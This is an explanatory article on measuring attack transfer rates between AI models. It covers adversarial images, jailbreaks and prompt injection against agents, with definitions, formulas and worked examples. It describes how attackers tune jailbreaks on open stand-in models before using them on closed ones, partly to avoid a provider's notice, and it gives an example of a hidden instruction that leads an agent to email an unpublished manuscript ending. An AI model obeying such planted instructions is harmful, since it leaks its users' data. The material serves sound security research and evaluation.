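# Measuring how often attacks transfer between AI models, and how the rates change over time

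## What an attack transfer rate is

An attack transfer rate is the share of attacks built against one AI model that also work on another. Researchers report such rates mainly for slightly altered images that make an image classifier give a wrong label, and for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a language model to comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse. The rate is the number of successes divided by the number of tries, but researchers count different things, so two published rates can differ widely even when the models behave alike.

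### The basic terms

Suppose a publisher of detective novels has trained its chatbot, model A, never to reveal an ending. The plain question "Who is the murderer?", asked about a particular novel, is a *request*. A reader discovers that a certain roundabout framing gets A to name the murderer, so the framed question is a jailbreak. The reader writes one for each of 50 novels, and A gives away 40 endings. A *judge* decides whether each answer gives away the ending, including in unclear cases such as a heavy hint or a confident wrong name. The judge may be a person, a fixed rule such as a search for certain words, or another language model. The *attack success rate*, or ASR, is the share of requests on which the judge finds that the attack succeeded, which here is 40 of 50, or 80%.

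A rival publisher has its own chatbot, model B, with the same policy. The reader pastes in the same 50 framed questions, unchanged, and B gives away 25 endings. A, the model the reader built the attacks against, is the *source model*, and B is the *target model*. (Many papers call the source the surrogate; *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) uses both words.) Counting all 50 attacks gives an *unconditional transfer rate* of 50%. The *conditional transfer rate* leaves out attacks that failed on the source. If 24 of the 25 successes came from the 40 attacks that had worked on A, this rate is 24 of 40, or 60%. If the reader asks B the 50 plain questions, with no attack, and it answers 10 of them, its *baseline compliance* is 20%. Only the success above that baseline, the *net transfer*, is due to the attacks.

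"Transfer" can also mean that an attack tuned for one request works on the same model when attached to a different request. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this transfer between prompts from transfer between models. An experiment can involve both at once. If an attack tuned for one request on model A fails for a different request on model B, researchers cannot tell from that failure whether the change of request or the change of model caused it.

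### Why attackers prepare on a stand-in

Many of the strongest models are closed, meaning that customers can send text and read the answers but the provider keeps the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) private. Some automatic attack methods need those weights to calculate which small change to the input will push the output the attacker's way. An attacker can do that calculation on an open-weight model, which anyone may download, and then send the finished attack to the closed one. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) gives this as the reason transfer is a security concern. *SEMA* (2026), which introduces a method for jailbreaks spread over several turns of conversation, describes a simpler variant in which the attacker writes many candidate attacks, tests them on a small or open model, and uses only the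 ones that work there against the large or closed one.

The transfer rate partly determines how likely an attacker is to be noticed. If half of finished attacks work on the closed model, the provider sees about two tries per success. If one in two hundred works, the provider sees about two hundred and has far more chances to notice. The provider doesn't see failures on the attacker's own computer.

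### From image classifiers to chatbots

The first measurements came from image recognition. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that changes a person would hardly see could make a neural network misclassify an image. Many of the altered images also misled networks with a different design, or networks trained on different data, although the researchers had expected such weak spots to be accidents of one network's training.

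Their table for classifiers of handwritten digits already has the form that later studies use, with sources in the rows and targets in the columns. For two networks that differed only in size, images altered against the larger caused a 20.3% error rate on the smaller, while images altered against the smaller caused a 6.6% error rate on the larger. A transfer rate therefore applies to an ordered pair of models, and the rate from A to B can be very different from the rate from B to A. As a control, the table also includes random noise somewhat stronger than the deliberate changes. The noise caused no errors on either network, so the transferred errors were not just the result of damaged pictures.

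Within three years researchers had turned this into an attack on commercial services. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, sent 800 queries to classifiers hosted by Amazon and by Google, trained a simple imitation on the answers, and built their attacks on the imitation. Amazon's classifier got 96.19% of the resulting inputs wrong and Google's 88.94%. These rates are high, but the source model was built to copy the target. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-Box Attacks*, skipped the imitation step and still caused Clarifai.com, an image-labelling service whose model and training data they did not know, to mislabel altered photographs. To compare open models, they used only 100 images that all five models labelled correctly before alteration, since an error on an image that a model already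 gets wrong is no evidence about the attack.

Research on attack transfer extended to language models in 2023, when *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues) reported that nonsense suffixes tuned on small open models also worked on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude.

Attacks still transfer between recent models, but very unevenly. For *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), Dziemian, Lin and colleagues ran a public contest in which people hid instructions in emails, web pages and code that an AI agent would read. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models, while none of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Ball and colleagues write that the field lacks a rigorous analysis of when and why transfer occurs, and Angell and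 colleagues call transfer inconsistent and unpredictable.

### The measurement as a chain

A transfer rate is the last link of a chain, and someone has to make a choice at each link:

1. The requests: which ones, how many, and whether complying with them would really be harmful.
2. The attack: the method that turns a request into an attack input. Its makers may have tuned it on the test requests or on others.
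3. The source model.
4. The target version, with its settings. Providers offer dated, fixed versions called *snapshots*, and the same snapshot can behave differently under another system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's text) or another temperature (how much randomness goes into its answers).
5. The *attempt budget*: how many tries each request gets before the attack counts as a failure.
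6. The judge. There may be two, one that steers the building of the attack and one that scores the result.
7. The aggregation: how single verdicts become one percentage.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, supply notation that fits most of these links into one line. Write $P_1, \dots, P_n$ for the requests and $\tau_{i,1}, \dots, \tau_{i,K}$ for the attacks tried on request $i$. Let $L$ be the target model, $\phi$ its settings, and $J$ the judge, which returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. When one success is enough, the rate is

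$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{k \le K}\ J\big(L(\tau_{i,k}(P_i);\phi);\,P_i\big).$$

This is the success rate of a direct attack if the attacks $\tau$ were developed on $L$ itself, and an unconditional transfer rate if they were developed on some other model $L_0$. The source model affects the rate only through the attacks and has no term of its own in the formula, so a paper can give the full formula without showing where the attacks came from.

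Aggregation gets the least attention of the seven, yet it can move the result from one end of the scale to the other. If an attack gets 10 tries at each of 10 requests and succeeds exactly once per request, it has succeeded on 10% of tries and 100% of requests. Both versions are in use. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that an ASR for jailbreaks is normally a share of goals met, although the name suggests a share of attacks. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran, the headline ASR divides successful attacks by all attempts, which is one reason its values run only from 0.5% to 8.5%. Angell and colleagues sampled ten responses to every attack and kept both the average and the highest of the judge's scores. One fully harmful answer and nine harmless ones would score 0.1 on the average and 1 on the highest.

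*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar view from experiments with eight attacks on three open models. It argues that an ASR depends jointly on the evaluation method, the attack's settings and the target's configuration, and that their effects can compound. A reader who sees only the final percentage cannot separate these effects.

### The quantity one wants and the rate one observes

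B gave away 25 of 50 endings on one set of questions, asked on one afternoon. The rival publisher wants to know how often attacks made this way on A would work on B across every novel it sells. Statisticians call that wider rate the *estimand* and the observed rate an *estimate* of it. Chouldechova and colleagues build their argument on this distinction. A statement that B's observed rate is higher than C's only describes what happened in a test. Anyone who concludes from it that B is less safe than C is comparing estimands, using the observed rates as evidence about them.

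To define the estimand, the quantity to be estimated, they ask for a precise criterion of success, a distribution of requests that covers the relevant kinds in the relevant proportions, and the conditions under which the attacker works. The experiment uses an imperfect substitute for each. For example, it uses a judge in place of the criterion and a finite list of prompts in place of the distribution.

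Some of the gap between an estimated rate and the rate it is meant to estimate is due to chance. With 25 successes in 50 independent requests, a conventional 95% interval runs from about 36% to 64%, so a second list of 50 novels could easily give a rate ten points away. More requests narrow that interval but don't fix the two problems that concern Chouldechova and colleagues most. They derive two conditions for a meaningful comparison from those problems.

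The first condition, which the paper calls conceptual coherence, is that the estimands must be comparable. In its example of a medical trial, 40% of patients survive on the standard treatment and 65% on a new one. These rates can be compared if both are measured after three years. But if the 65% is measured after two years, anyone who dies in the third year counts as a death on the standard treatment and a survivor on the new one. Adding patients would not fix this, because the two percentages measure different things. According to the paper, a reasonable medical study would probably not make this mistake, but jailbreak research has. One published comparison set the best of 392 responses under one method against a single response under another. A transfer study makes the same mistake if it gives B's rate over the attacks that worked on the source and C's rate over all attacks.

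The other condition is measurement validity, which means that the observed rates must measure the estimands. A problem with either the judge or the requests can violate this condition. For example, one study found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were especially easy to jailbreak on political activities, with a success rate above 80%. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests behind that finding against OpenAI's usage policy. Complying would clearly violate the policy for one request, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. Much of the reported success rate may therefore reflect ordinary helpfulness rather than jailbreaking.

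Repeating an identical procedure doesn't guarantee validity either, which matters for anyone who follows a rate over time. In the paper's example, a benchmark ends up in the training data of a system's next version. The second test has the same items as the first, but its score no longer measures the same thing.

### A headline and what it leaves open

Imagine a paper, or a news report about one, with the line "60% transfer to model B". A reader would need answers to at least these questions before using the number:

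- What did B have to do? Any wrong or disallowed output may have counted (*untargeted success*), or only the particular output the attacker chose (*targeted success*).
- 60% of what? The detective-novel test gave 60% over the attacks that had worked on A and 50% over all of them. Papers use almost the same name for both quantities. *JailBound* (2026) defines its "transfer success rate" over every attack optimised on the source, while the "transfer attack success rate" in SEMA covers only prompts that had already succeeded there.
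- How often does B comply when nobody attacks it? *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an attack, built on a small open model, that scored 26% on GPT-5. With no attack the score was 24%. On Claude Sonnet 4.5 the attack scored 20% and the plain requests 30%, so on that model the attack did worse than simply asking.
- How many tries did each request get, and was one success enough?
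- Who or what was the judge, and did anyone check its verdicts on B's answers in particular? Nguyen and colleagues measured one attack at 96.0% with a keyword rule and at 2.7% with a language model as judge.
- Which B? The name may cover several snapshots, and the provider may since have issued a *patch*, a change to the model or to the filters around it that stops a known attack. If so, the useful figure is *retention*, the share of attacks that worked on the earlier version and still work on the later one.
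- Which attacks and which targets did the authors leave out? B may be the best result of several. Selection can also push a rate down: Dziemian and colleagues published 95 of the attacks that had worked on Qwen, and chose ones that had not transferred to any closed model. Anyone who measures transfer to those same models with that public set should expect a rate near zero.

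## Choosing what counts as success: any failure or a chosen one

The first choice in measuring transfer is whether to count untargeted or targeted success. If an attacker alters a photograph of a pug, untargeted success means the model gives any label other than "pug", while targeted success requires the label the attacker chose in advance, such as "sea lion".

### Definitions and chance levels

Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *BlackboxBench*, a benchmark of 59 attack methods, write the two criteria as conditions on a single output. Let $f$ be the target classifier, $x'$ the altered image, $y$ its true label and $t \neq y$ the label the attacker chose. Then

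$$\text{untargeted success: } f(x') \neq y, \qquad \text{targeted success: } f(x') = t.$$

Since the target label $t$ is a wrong label, every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so the targeted rate can't exceed the untargeted rate on the same images. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024), a paper on improving targeted transfer, describes an untargeted attack as a targeted attack on whichever wrong label is easiest to reach.

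The criteria also have very different chance levels. For untargeted success, the chance level is the target's ordinary error rate. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) lists the accuracy of 18 classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The best classifier labels 82.7% of photographs correctly and the worst 41.5%. An attack that left every photograph unchanged would therefore score 17.3% against the best classifier and 58.5% against the worst.

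Many studies remove this floor by testing only on images that the target model labels correctly before the attack. But random changes to the images can bring some of it back. Liu and colleagues added random noise about as large as the changes their attacks made, and five classifiers that had labelled all the originals correctly mislabelled between 14% and 33% of the noisy copies.

If a classifier guessed at random among $K$ classes, a targeted attack would succeed about once in $K$ tries, which is 10% for ten classes and 0.1% for ImageNet. Real classifiers don't guess, so the chance rate is usually lower. If the target model gets a share $e$ of the images wrong, and the experimenter draws the chosen label $t$ at random from the $K-1$ wrong labels, the model's answer will match $t$ with probability $e/(K-1)$. With $e = 33\%$ and $K = 1000$, that is about one image in 3,000. In the noise test,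 none of the five classifiers gave the chosen label. So a targeted rate of 2% on ImageNet can be good evidence of transfer, even though an untargeted rate of 20% may be no better than noise.

### Wrong labels transfer, chosen labels rarely do

Liu and colleagues were the first to measure both untargeted and targeted transfer between large ImageNet classifiers. They built attacks against each of five networks and tried them on the other four. The untargeted attacks succeeded on 61% to 95% of images, depending on the pair of networks. The targeted attacks always produced the chosen label on the network they were built against, but did so on only 0% to 4% of images when tried on the others. Making the alterations about a third larger raised the highest targeted transfer rate only to 5%.

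Their plots of how each network labels the neighbourhood of one photograph suggest why. The correctly labelled region has nearly the same outline for all the networks, so a change that moves the image outside it on one network tends to do so on the others. Outside that region, the labels differ from network to network. In the plane they plotted, which ran along one network's gradient, no network used more than 21 of the 1,000 labels, so most labels an attacker might choose did not appear there.

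Attacking several sources at once raised targeted success to between 11% and 46%. The researchers averaged the outputs of four networks, searched for an alteration that moved the average towards the chosen label, and tried the result on the fifth. These alterations were larger than the original single-source ones, but size can't explain the increase, because single-source attacks of the same size had stayed at 5% or below. Untargeted attacks built this way worked on 94% to 100% of images, with smaller alterations than before.

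In the test on Clarifai.com, the commercial labelling service, the same outputs gave very different success rates depending on the criterion. Of 100 photographs altered using one source network to produce chosen labels, 57% received labels unrelated to the picture and 2% received labels close to the chosen one. With several source networks, the rates were 76% and 18%. The researchers had to judge closeness themselves because Clarifai had its own vocabulary. For one photograph of a pug, altered to produce the label "sea lion", the service returned "sea seal" and "ocean".

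Later methods have narrowed the gap. In *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021) tested projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that changes the image in small steps along the source's gradient. It produced the chosen label on 95.67% of images on its source but on 0.20% to 0.31% on four other networks, two or three times the rate of random guessing. Their method, which trains a separate network to generate the alterations, reached 32.63% from the same source to one of those four networks.

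Researchers define "targeted" differently. In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, Katzir and Elovici (2021) call a transfer targeted when the target model gives the same wrong label as the source model, whether or not an attacker wanted that label. They trained 100 target networks with the source's design and training data, differing only in their random starting weights. For each altered image, they computed a transfer expectation, the share of the 100 targets it misled. On handwritten digits, the mean was 0.08 for untargeted transfer and 0.02 for targeted transfer by their definition. On small photographs in ten classes, the means were 0.36 and 0.23.

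These values are low for targets so similar to the source, probably because the attack searches for altered images right at the boundary where the source changes its label. Even a slightly different boundary on the target is then enough to make the attack fail.

Dividing one mean by the other gives the share of cases in which a misled target repeated the source's mistake, which was about a quarter on digits and nearly two thirds on photographs. A random pick among nine wrong labels would match 11% of the time. Liu and colleagues saw the same tendency on ImageNet, where two networks that both mislabelled an image agreed on the wrong label in 12% to 40% of cases, out of 999 possible wrong labels. Models share many of their mistakes, but mostly not the ones an attacker would have chosen, so a "targeted" rate in Katzir and Elovici's sense doesn't measure how well an attacker can control the target.

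### How smaller choices move the rate

A classifier ranks all its labels, and researchers may look only at the first (top-1) or at the first five (top-5). Switching from top-1 to top-5 makes untargeted success harder, since the true label must drop out of the top five, and targeted success easier, since the chosen label may appear anywhere among them. In the data of Liu and colleagues, untargeted transfer from GoogLeNet to ResNet-101 falls from 62% under top-1 to 29% under top-5. Targeted transfer to ResNet-152 rises from 38% to 87% for attacks built on four source models.

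Transfer rates also depend on how much an attack alters the image. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. When Liu and colleagues' untargeted attacks typically changed these values by 1.2 to 1.6 (root mean square), they still worked on every image on the source network, but on only 0% to 16% of images on other networks. The 61% to 95% reported above came from changes of about 23, with the same networks and photographs.

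Most later papers limit the largest change instead of the typical one. A limit of 16/255 means that no colour value may move by more than 16 steps out of 255. In *D2B*, Xu, Tao and Zhang (2020) compare images altered within 5/255 and 16/255, and note that the eye can detect the alteration at the larger limit. The typical change can't exceed the largest, so the images with a typical change of 23 would break even the 16/255 limit. Comparisons between the 2016 untargeted rates and recent ones should account for this difference.

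The number of optimisation steps affects targeted transfer more than untargeted transfer. An attack such as PGD improves the image step by step on the source model. These steps take computing time but don't count towards the attempt budget, which covers only tries on the target. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) found in *On Success and Simplicity* that untargeted transfer levels off after a few steps, while targeted transfer keeps rising for much longer. Researchers commonly stopped both at 20 steps or fewer, which made targeted transfer look harder than it is. Comparisons between attacks that were still improving could also be misleading.

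They trace part of the problem to the quantity that attackers usually minimise, the cross-entropy loss. Write $z_t$ for the source's raw score for the chosen label and $p_t$ for the probability it assigns to that label. The loss is $-\log p_t$, and its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_t)}{\partial z_t} = p_t - 1.$$

As the source model's probability for the chosen class, $p_t$, approaches 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss approaches zero, so further steps hardly change the image. If the attacker minimises the negative logit, $-z_t$, instead, the gradient with respect to $z_t$ is always $-1$ and the image keeps moving towards the chosen class. With this change and more steps, simple attacks did better than complex ones that needed extra training data.

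Success on the source model is a poor guide to when to stop optimizing a targeted attack. Su and colleagues found that a one-step targeted attack worked less than 3% of the time even on the network it was built against, but that ten small steps were enough to make such attacks work well there. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that an attacker who stops at that point loses much of the transfer that more steps would achieve.

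### A stricter protocol for images

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, argue that the usual test, untargeted success at 16/255, overstates transfer. A large alteration can spoil the picture itself. Several models may then fail on it much as they would on a badly blurred photograph, without sharing any specific weakness. The paper proposes four controls:

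- Untargeted success at 4/255, the main test. A smaller alteration has less chance of spoiling the picture.
- Targeted success at 16/255. A spoiled picture may push a model into some error, but it is unlikely to push it to the attacker's label.
- Transfer between two networks of the same design, one with ordinary training and one trained to resist attacks. This guards against crediting transfer to a shared design. At 4/255, no attack got above 6.4% in either direction between two such networks.
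- Only images that every system under comparison gets right before the attack.

The researchers also report targeted success at 4/255, but only as a stress test, because nearly every attack scores close to zero and the result can't be used to distinguish good attacks from bad ones. The table gives average transfer from an ordinary ResNet-50 to three networks of other designs, for plain PGD and for OPS, the strongest of the seven attacks compared.

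| Criterion | Limit | PGD | OPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 16/255 | 6.2% | 71.9% |
| Untargeted | 4/255 | 2.8% | 14.3% |
| Targeted | 16/255 | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Targeted | 4/255 | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The same attack on the same models can thus have a transfer rate of 72% or almost zero. Spoiled pictures may not explain the whole difference. PGD worked under the same 16/255 limit as OPS and caused errors on only 6.2% of images, so a change of that size doesn't ruin a photograph by itself. A tighter limit reduces the damage to the picture but also leaves less room for a real attack, and the drop from 71.9% to 14.3% mixes the two effects. A random-noise control at each limit, like the one Liu and colleagues ran, would help separate them.

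The targeted results need further caution because Wang and colleagues list ten optimisation steps for attacks on classifiers, well inside the range that Zhao and colleagues consider too short. OPS produced the chosen label on 100% of images on its source model at 16/255, so its 11.7% does measure transfer, though more steps might have raised it. Another attack, AWT, produced the chosen label on only 13.6% of images on its own source model, so its targeted transfer rate of 0.0% mostly reflects that earlier failure. In the usual untargeted test, AWT scored 50.2%, among the three best.

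### Chosen captions

Models that take an image and answer in free text have no fixed list of labels. An attacker can still choose a target, for example by picking another photograph and altering the original image until the model describes that photograph instead. Researchers then have to decide how closely the description must match the target for the attack to count as a success.

In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) count an attack as successful when the model's answer agrees in meaning with the scene the attacker chose rather than the original. By this criterion, attacks on GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded up to 93% of the time, although the attacker sent nothing to those models while building the attacks. That is far above the targeted rates for classifiers, but the criterion is easier to meet because many sentences can agree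 with one scene.

*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) defines success at several levels of strictness. It takes the main nouns from the chosen caption and checks whether the model's description contains any, most or all of them. If the chosen caption mentions a lighthouse, a cliff and a boat, "a lighthouse on a beach" passes only the first test, and "a lighthouse on a cliff" passes the first two. The paper also has a language model rate the similarity of the description to the chosen caption from 0 to 1, and reports success at thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7. *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.5 and a different model to score similarity. All of these papers call the result an attack success rate.

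*SGHA-Attack* (2026) reports both a fooling rate, the looser criterion, and a target rate, the stricter one, and the two can differ widely. On UniDiffuser, a model that handles both images and text, one existing attack has a fooling rate of 73.3% but a target rate of 23.1%. The choice of criterion can also change how attacks rank. MF-it has a higher fooling rate than AdvDiffVLM (91.1% versus 90.2%) but a lower target rate (48.2% versus 51.9%).

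### A ladder for language models

An attacker can specify a text output as loosely or as exactly as they like. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022), a study of attacks on speech recognition, compares the ten labels available to an attack on a ten-class image classifier with the roughly $10^{26}$ transcriptions that five English words can make. Its hypothesis is that attacks transfer less often the more precisely the attacker specifies the output. An exact sentence would almost never appear by chance, so even a few successes on a target model would be strong evidence of transfer.

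Jailbreak studies use criteria that range between these extremes. It helps to think of them as a ladder:

1. *No refusal.* The model says anything other than that it won't help.
2. *On-topic compliance.* The model tries to do what the request asks, well or badly.
3. *Useful harmful content.* The answer contains what the request was after, and it is correct enough to use.
4. *An exact chosen string.* The model produces the particular words the attacker specified.

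The first level corresponds to untargeted success and the last to targeted success. The middle two have no real counterpart for a classifier, because its labels are either right or wrong.

Suppose the reader of detective novels who pasted 50 framed questions into model B also had an exact sentence in mind for each novel. B refuses 10 times, praises the author's style 8 times without refusing or answering the question, and confidently names the wrong character 7 times. It names the real murderer the other 25 times, including 3 times in the exact sentence the reader wanted.

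| What counts as success | Successes out of 50 | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal | 40 | 80% |
| On-topic compliance | 32 | 64% |
| The real ending | 25 | 50% |
| The exact sentence | 3 | 6% |

B and the attacks are the same in every row. The choice of rung can also decide which of two models looks safer. Suppose a model C refuses 22 of the same questions and gives away the real ending in the other 28. C looks much safer than B on the first rung (56% against 80%) but slightly worse on the third (56% against 50%). The publisher cares about endings, so the third rung is the one to use.

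Nguyen and colleagues found a wide gap between the results of a keyword rule and those of a language model used as judge. Part of the gap is probably due to the judges testing different rungs. Keyword rules for jailbreaks typically search for stock refusal phrases, which tests only the first rung, whether the model refused, while a language model can check whether the answer is useful. The rest of the gap may come from either judge misapplying its own criterion.

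The upper rungs also have a drawback, because they test the target's knowledge as well as its resistance to the attack. When B names the wrong character, it has complied with the attack but lacks the knowledge to answer correctly. A low rate on the third rung can therefore mean that the target resisted or that it lacked the knowledge, and these are very different findings for a provider. A more knowledgeable version of B that complied just as often would score higher. Reporting the second rung beside the third helps separate the two explanations and requires no new outputs from the model.

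### Any deviation or the attacker's exact action

An agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. An attack on an agent succeeds under the loosest criterion if the agent deviates in any way from the task its user set, and under the strictest only if the agent completes the exact action the attacker chose.

Suppose the publisher has an agent that summarises incoming manuscripts, and one manuscript contains a hidden instruction to email an unpublished ending to an attacker. The publisher runs the test 50 times. In 30 runs the agent finishes its summary as usual. In 9 it stops and warns the editor about the hidden instruction. In 6 it tries to obey but attaches the wrong file, and in 5 it sends the ending to the attacker. The attack's success rate is 40% if any deviation counts, 22% if trying to obey counts, and 10% if only sending the ending does.

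In nearly half of the deviations in this example, the agent does what the publisher would want. A classifier's wrong label is always an error, but counting any deviation by an agent as a success puts a good defence in the same category as a successful theft. If the attacker's aim was to stop the work, though, the 9 warnings are successes too. The criterion therefore has to follow from a stated goal. Anyone who compares rates from the contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran with those from another agent test should first check that both require the agent to get equally far in carrying out the attack.

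## Choosing the denominator: all attacks or only those that worked on the source

After deciding what counts as success, an experimenter must choose whether to divide by every attack built or only by those that worked on the source model. Suppose the experimenter builds 100 attacks against model A and tries each one once on A and once on B.

| | Works on B | Fails on B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
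| Works on A | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Fails on A | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

This table gives four different rates:

- The unconditional transfer rate is 24 of 100, or 24%.
- The conditional transfer rate is 18 of 40, or 45%.
- The *joint rate*, the share of all attacks that work on both models, is 18 of 100, or 18%.
- The rate among source failures is 6 of 60, or 10%.

The unconditional rate is a weighted average of the conditional rate and the rate among source failures, with the attack success rate on the source as the weight. Write $s$ for the ASR on the source, $c$ for the conditional rate, $f$ for the rate among source failures and $u$ for the unconditional rate. Then

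$$u = s\,c + (1-s)\,f = 0.40 \times 0.45 + 0.60 \times 0.10 = 0.24.$$

So the unconditional rate can rise even if attacks that work on the source are no more likely to work on the target. If an improved method made 80 of 100 attacks work on A, and $c$ and $f$ stayed the same, $u$ would rise from 24% to 38%.

### Which question each rate answers

An attacker who can run A locally will probably discard the 60 attacks that fail on it and send only the other 40 to B. For that attacker, the relevant transfer rate is 45%, or about 2.2 tries on B per success, compared with about 4.2 without the filter. However, filtering also discards 6 of the 24 attacks that work on B. If tries on B are cheap and unmonitored, the discarded attacks may be worth sending too, since 10% of them succeed.

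For the publisher of B, 24% is the better forecast if people copy untested attacks from a public collection, and 45% is better if they first test the attacks on A and use only those that work.

A defender may also want to read the table in the other direction. Of the 24 attacks that work on B, 18 also work on A, so testing on A would have revealed 75% of them. This share matters to anyone who uses a cheap model as an early warning for an expensive one. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) proposes a guard of this kind, in which a small model drafts several answers to each incoming prompt and the guard blocks the prompt if too many of the drafts look unsafe. It can only catch attacks that affect the small model too.

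Researchers who study shared weaknesses need a comparison with chance. If success on A were unrelated to success on B, about 40% × 24% = 9.6% of attacks would still work on both. The observed 18% is nearly twice that. The link also shows in the conditional rates, since 45% of the attacks that worked on A also worked on B, compared with 10% of those that failed on A. The 45% alone wouldn't show a link, because attacks that failed on A might work on B just as often. Even a clear excess over chance doesn't prove that the models share a flaw, since some requests may be easy on any model.

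### What happens when source and target swap places

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combined 18 ordinary tasks with 35 hidden-instruction templates and ran all 630 combinations on six models. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked the planted button or link. The paper defines transferability as the share of successful attacks on one model that also succeed on another, which is a conditional rate.

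From GPT-5 to DeepSeek-R1 the rate was 88.8%, and from DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-5 it was 26.0%. GPT-5 had fallen for 80 attacks and DeepSeek-R1 for 273, so the counts behind both percentages can be worked out:

| | Works on DeepSeek-R1 | Fails on DeepSeek-R1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works on GPT-5 | 71 | 9 | 80 |
| Fails on GPT-5 | 202 | 348 | 550 |
| Total | 273 | 357 | 630 |

Both rates count the same 71 attacks, but one divides them by 80 and the other by 273. When two models face the same fixed set of attacks, the ratio of the two conditional rates always equals the ratio of the two ASRs, so the asymmetry adds no information beyond the ASRs. This does not apply to the asymmetry between digit classifiers in the 2013 experiments, because the researchers built separate images against each network.

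Of the 80 attacks that worked on GPT-5, 71 also worked on DeepSeek-R1. If the successes were unrelated, about 35 would have. Korgul and colleagues conclude that the attacks that break the strongest model are roughly a subset of those that break weaker ones, and the overlap supports this for these two models. They also advise that an adversary can develop attacks against the most robust agent and expect them to transfer. That is sound if the adversary wants a high success rate per try, but keeping only the attacks that worked on GPT-5 would have discarded 202 others that work on DeepSeek-R1.

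The explanation that transferability goes with a model's robustness is harder to accept. Attacks that succeeded on Llama 4 Maverick transferred to the other five models 70% of the time on average, about the same as the 69% for Claude Sonnet 3.7. Both models had low attack success rates (17% and 20%), but Llama completed only 22% of the ordinary tasks, while Claude completed 83%. Llama's low attack success rate may partly reflect how often it fails to complete tasks in general. A source model can have a high conditional transfer rate when few attacks succeed on it, regardless of why the other attacks fail.

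### Similar names for different rates

A metric's name does not reliably show which denominator it uses. The "transfer attack success rate" (TASR) in *SEMA* is conditional, while the "transfer success rate" (TSR) in *JailBound* is unconditional. *ICON* (2026) reports a "transfer ASR", which sounds unconditional, but it tested the other models only on prompts that had already jailbroken the source. Notation can also mislead. *JailBound* writes its rate as $\text{TSR}(M_b \mid M_a, \dots)$, which looks like a conditional probability, but the bar only introduces the model used to build the attacks.

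*Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, 2020), a paper on image classifiers, reports both kinds of rate under separate names. The "untargeted transfer rate" is the share, of the images that fool the source, that also fool the target. The "targeted transfer rate" is the share, of the images that the source gives the chosen label, that the target also gives that label. These two rates are conditional, while "error" and "targeted success rate" divide by all the attacked images.

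With these conditional rates, the usual rule that the targeted rate never exceeds the untargeted one can fail. Suppose 90 of 100 altered images fool the source, and 45 of those also fool the target. Suppose also that the source gives the attacker's chosen label to 10 of the 100 images, and the target gives that label to 8 of those 10. The untargeted transfer rate is then 50% (45/90), and the targeted rate is 80% (8/10) because its denominator is much smaller.

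The 2023 survey by Gu and colleagues defines "fooling rate" in two ways. Its evaluation section defines it as $Q/P$, where $P$ is the number of altered images that fool the source and $Q$ is the number of those that also fool the target. Its glossary defines it as the percentage of images that the target misclassifies, whether or not they also fool the source. A more recent review, *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), measures transferability by the plain ASR on the target.

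The "transferability rate" of Cai and colleagues sounds conditional in words. They introduce it as "the proportion of successful jailbreaks that transfer from large to small models". Their formula, in slightly simplified notation, is

$$\text{TR} = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I}\ \frac{1}{b}\sum_{j=1}^{b}\big(\ell^{\,\text{large}}_{i} \wedge \ell^{\,\text{small}}_{ij}\big).$$

Here $I$ is the set of harmful requests, $b$ is the number of answers drawn from the small model, and each $\ell$ is 1 if a classifier labels the answer unsafe. The symbol $\wedge$ means "and", so a term counts only if both models gave an unsafe answer. Since the sum is divided by all requests, including those where the attack failed on the large model, this is a joint rate and can't exceed the ASR on the large model. A low value may mean that jailbreaks didn't carry over to the small model or that few worked on the large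 one, and only the first would be a problem for their guard.

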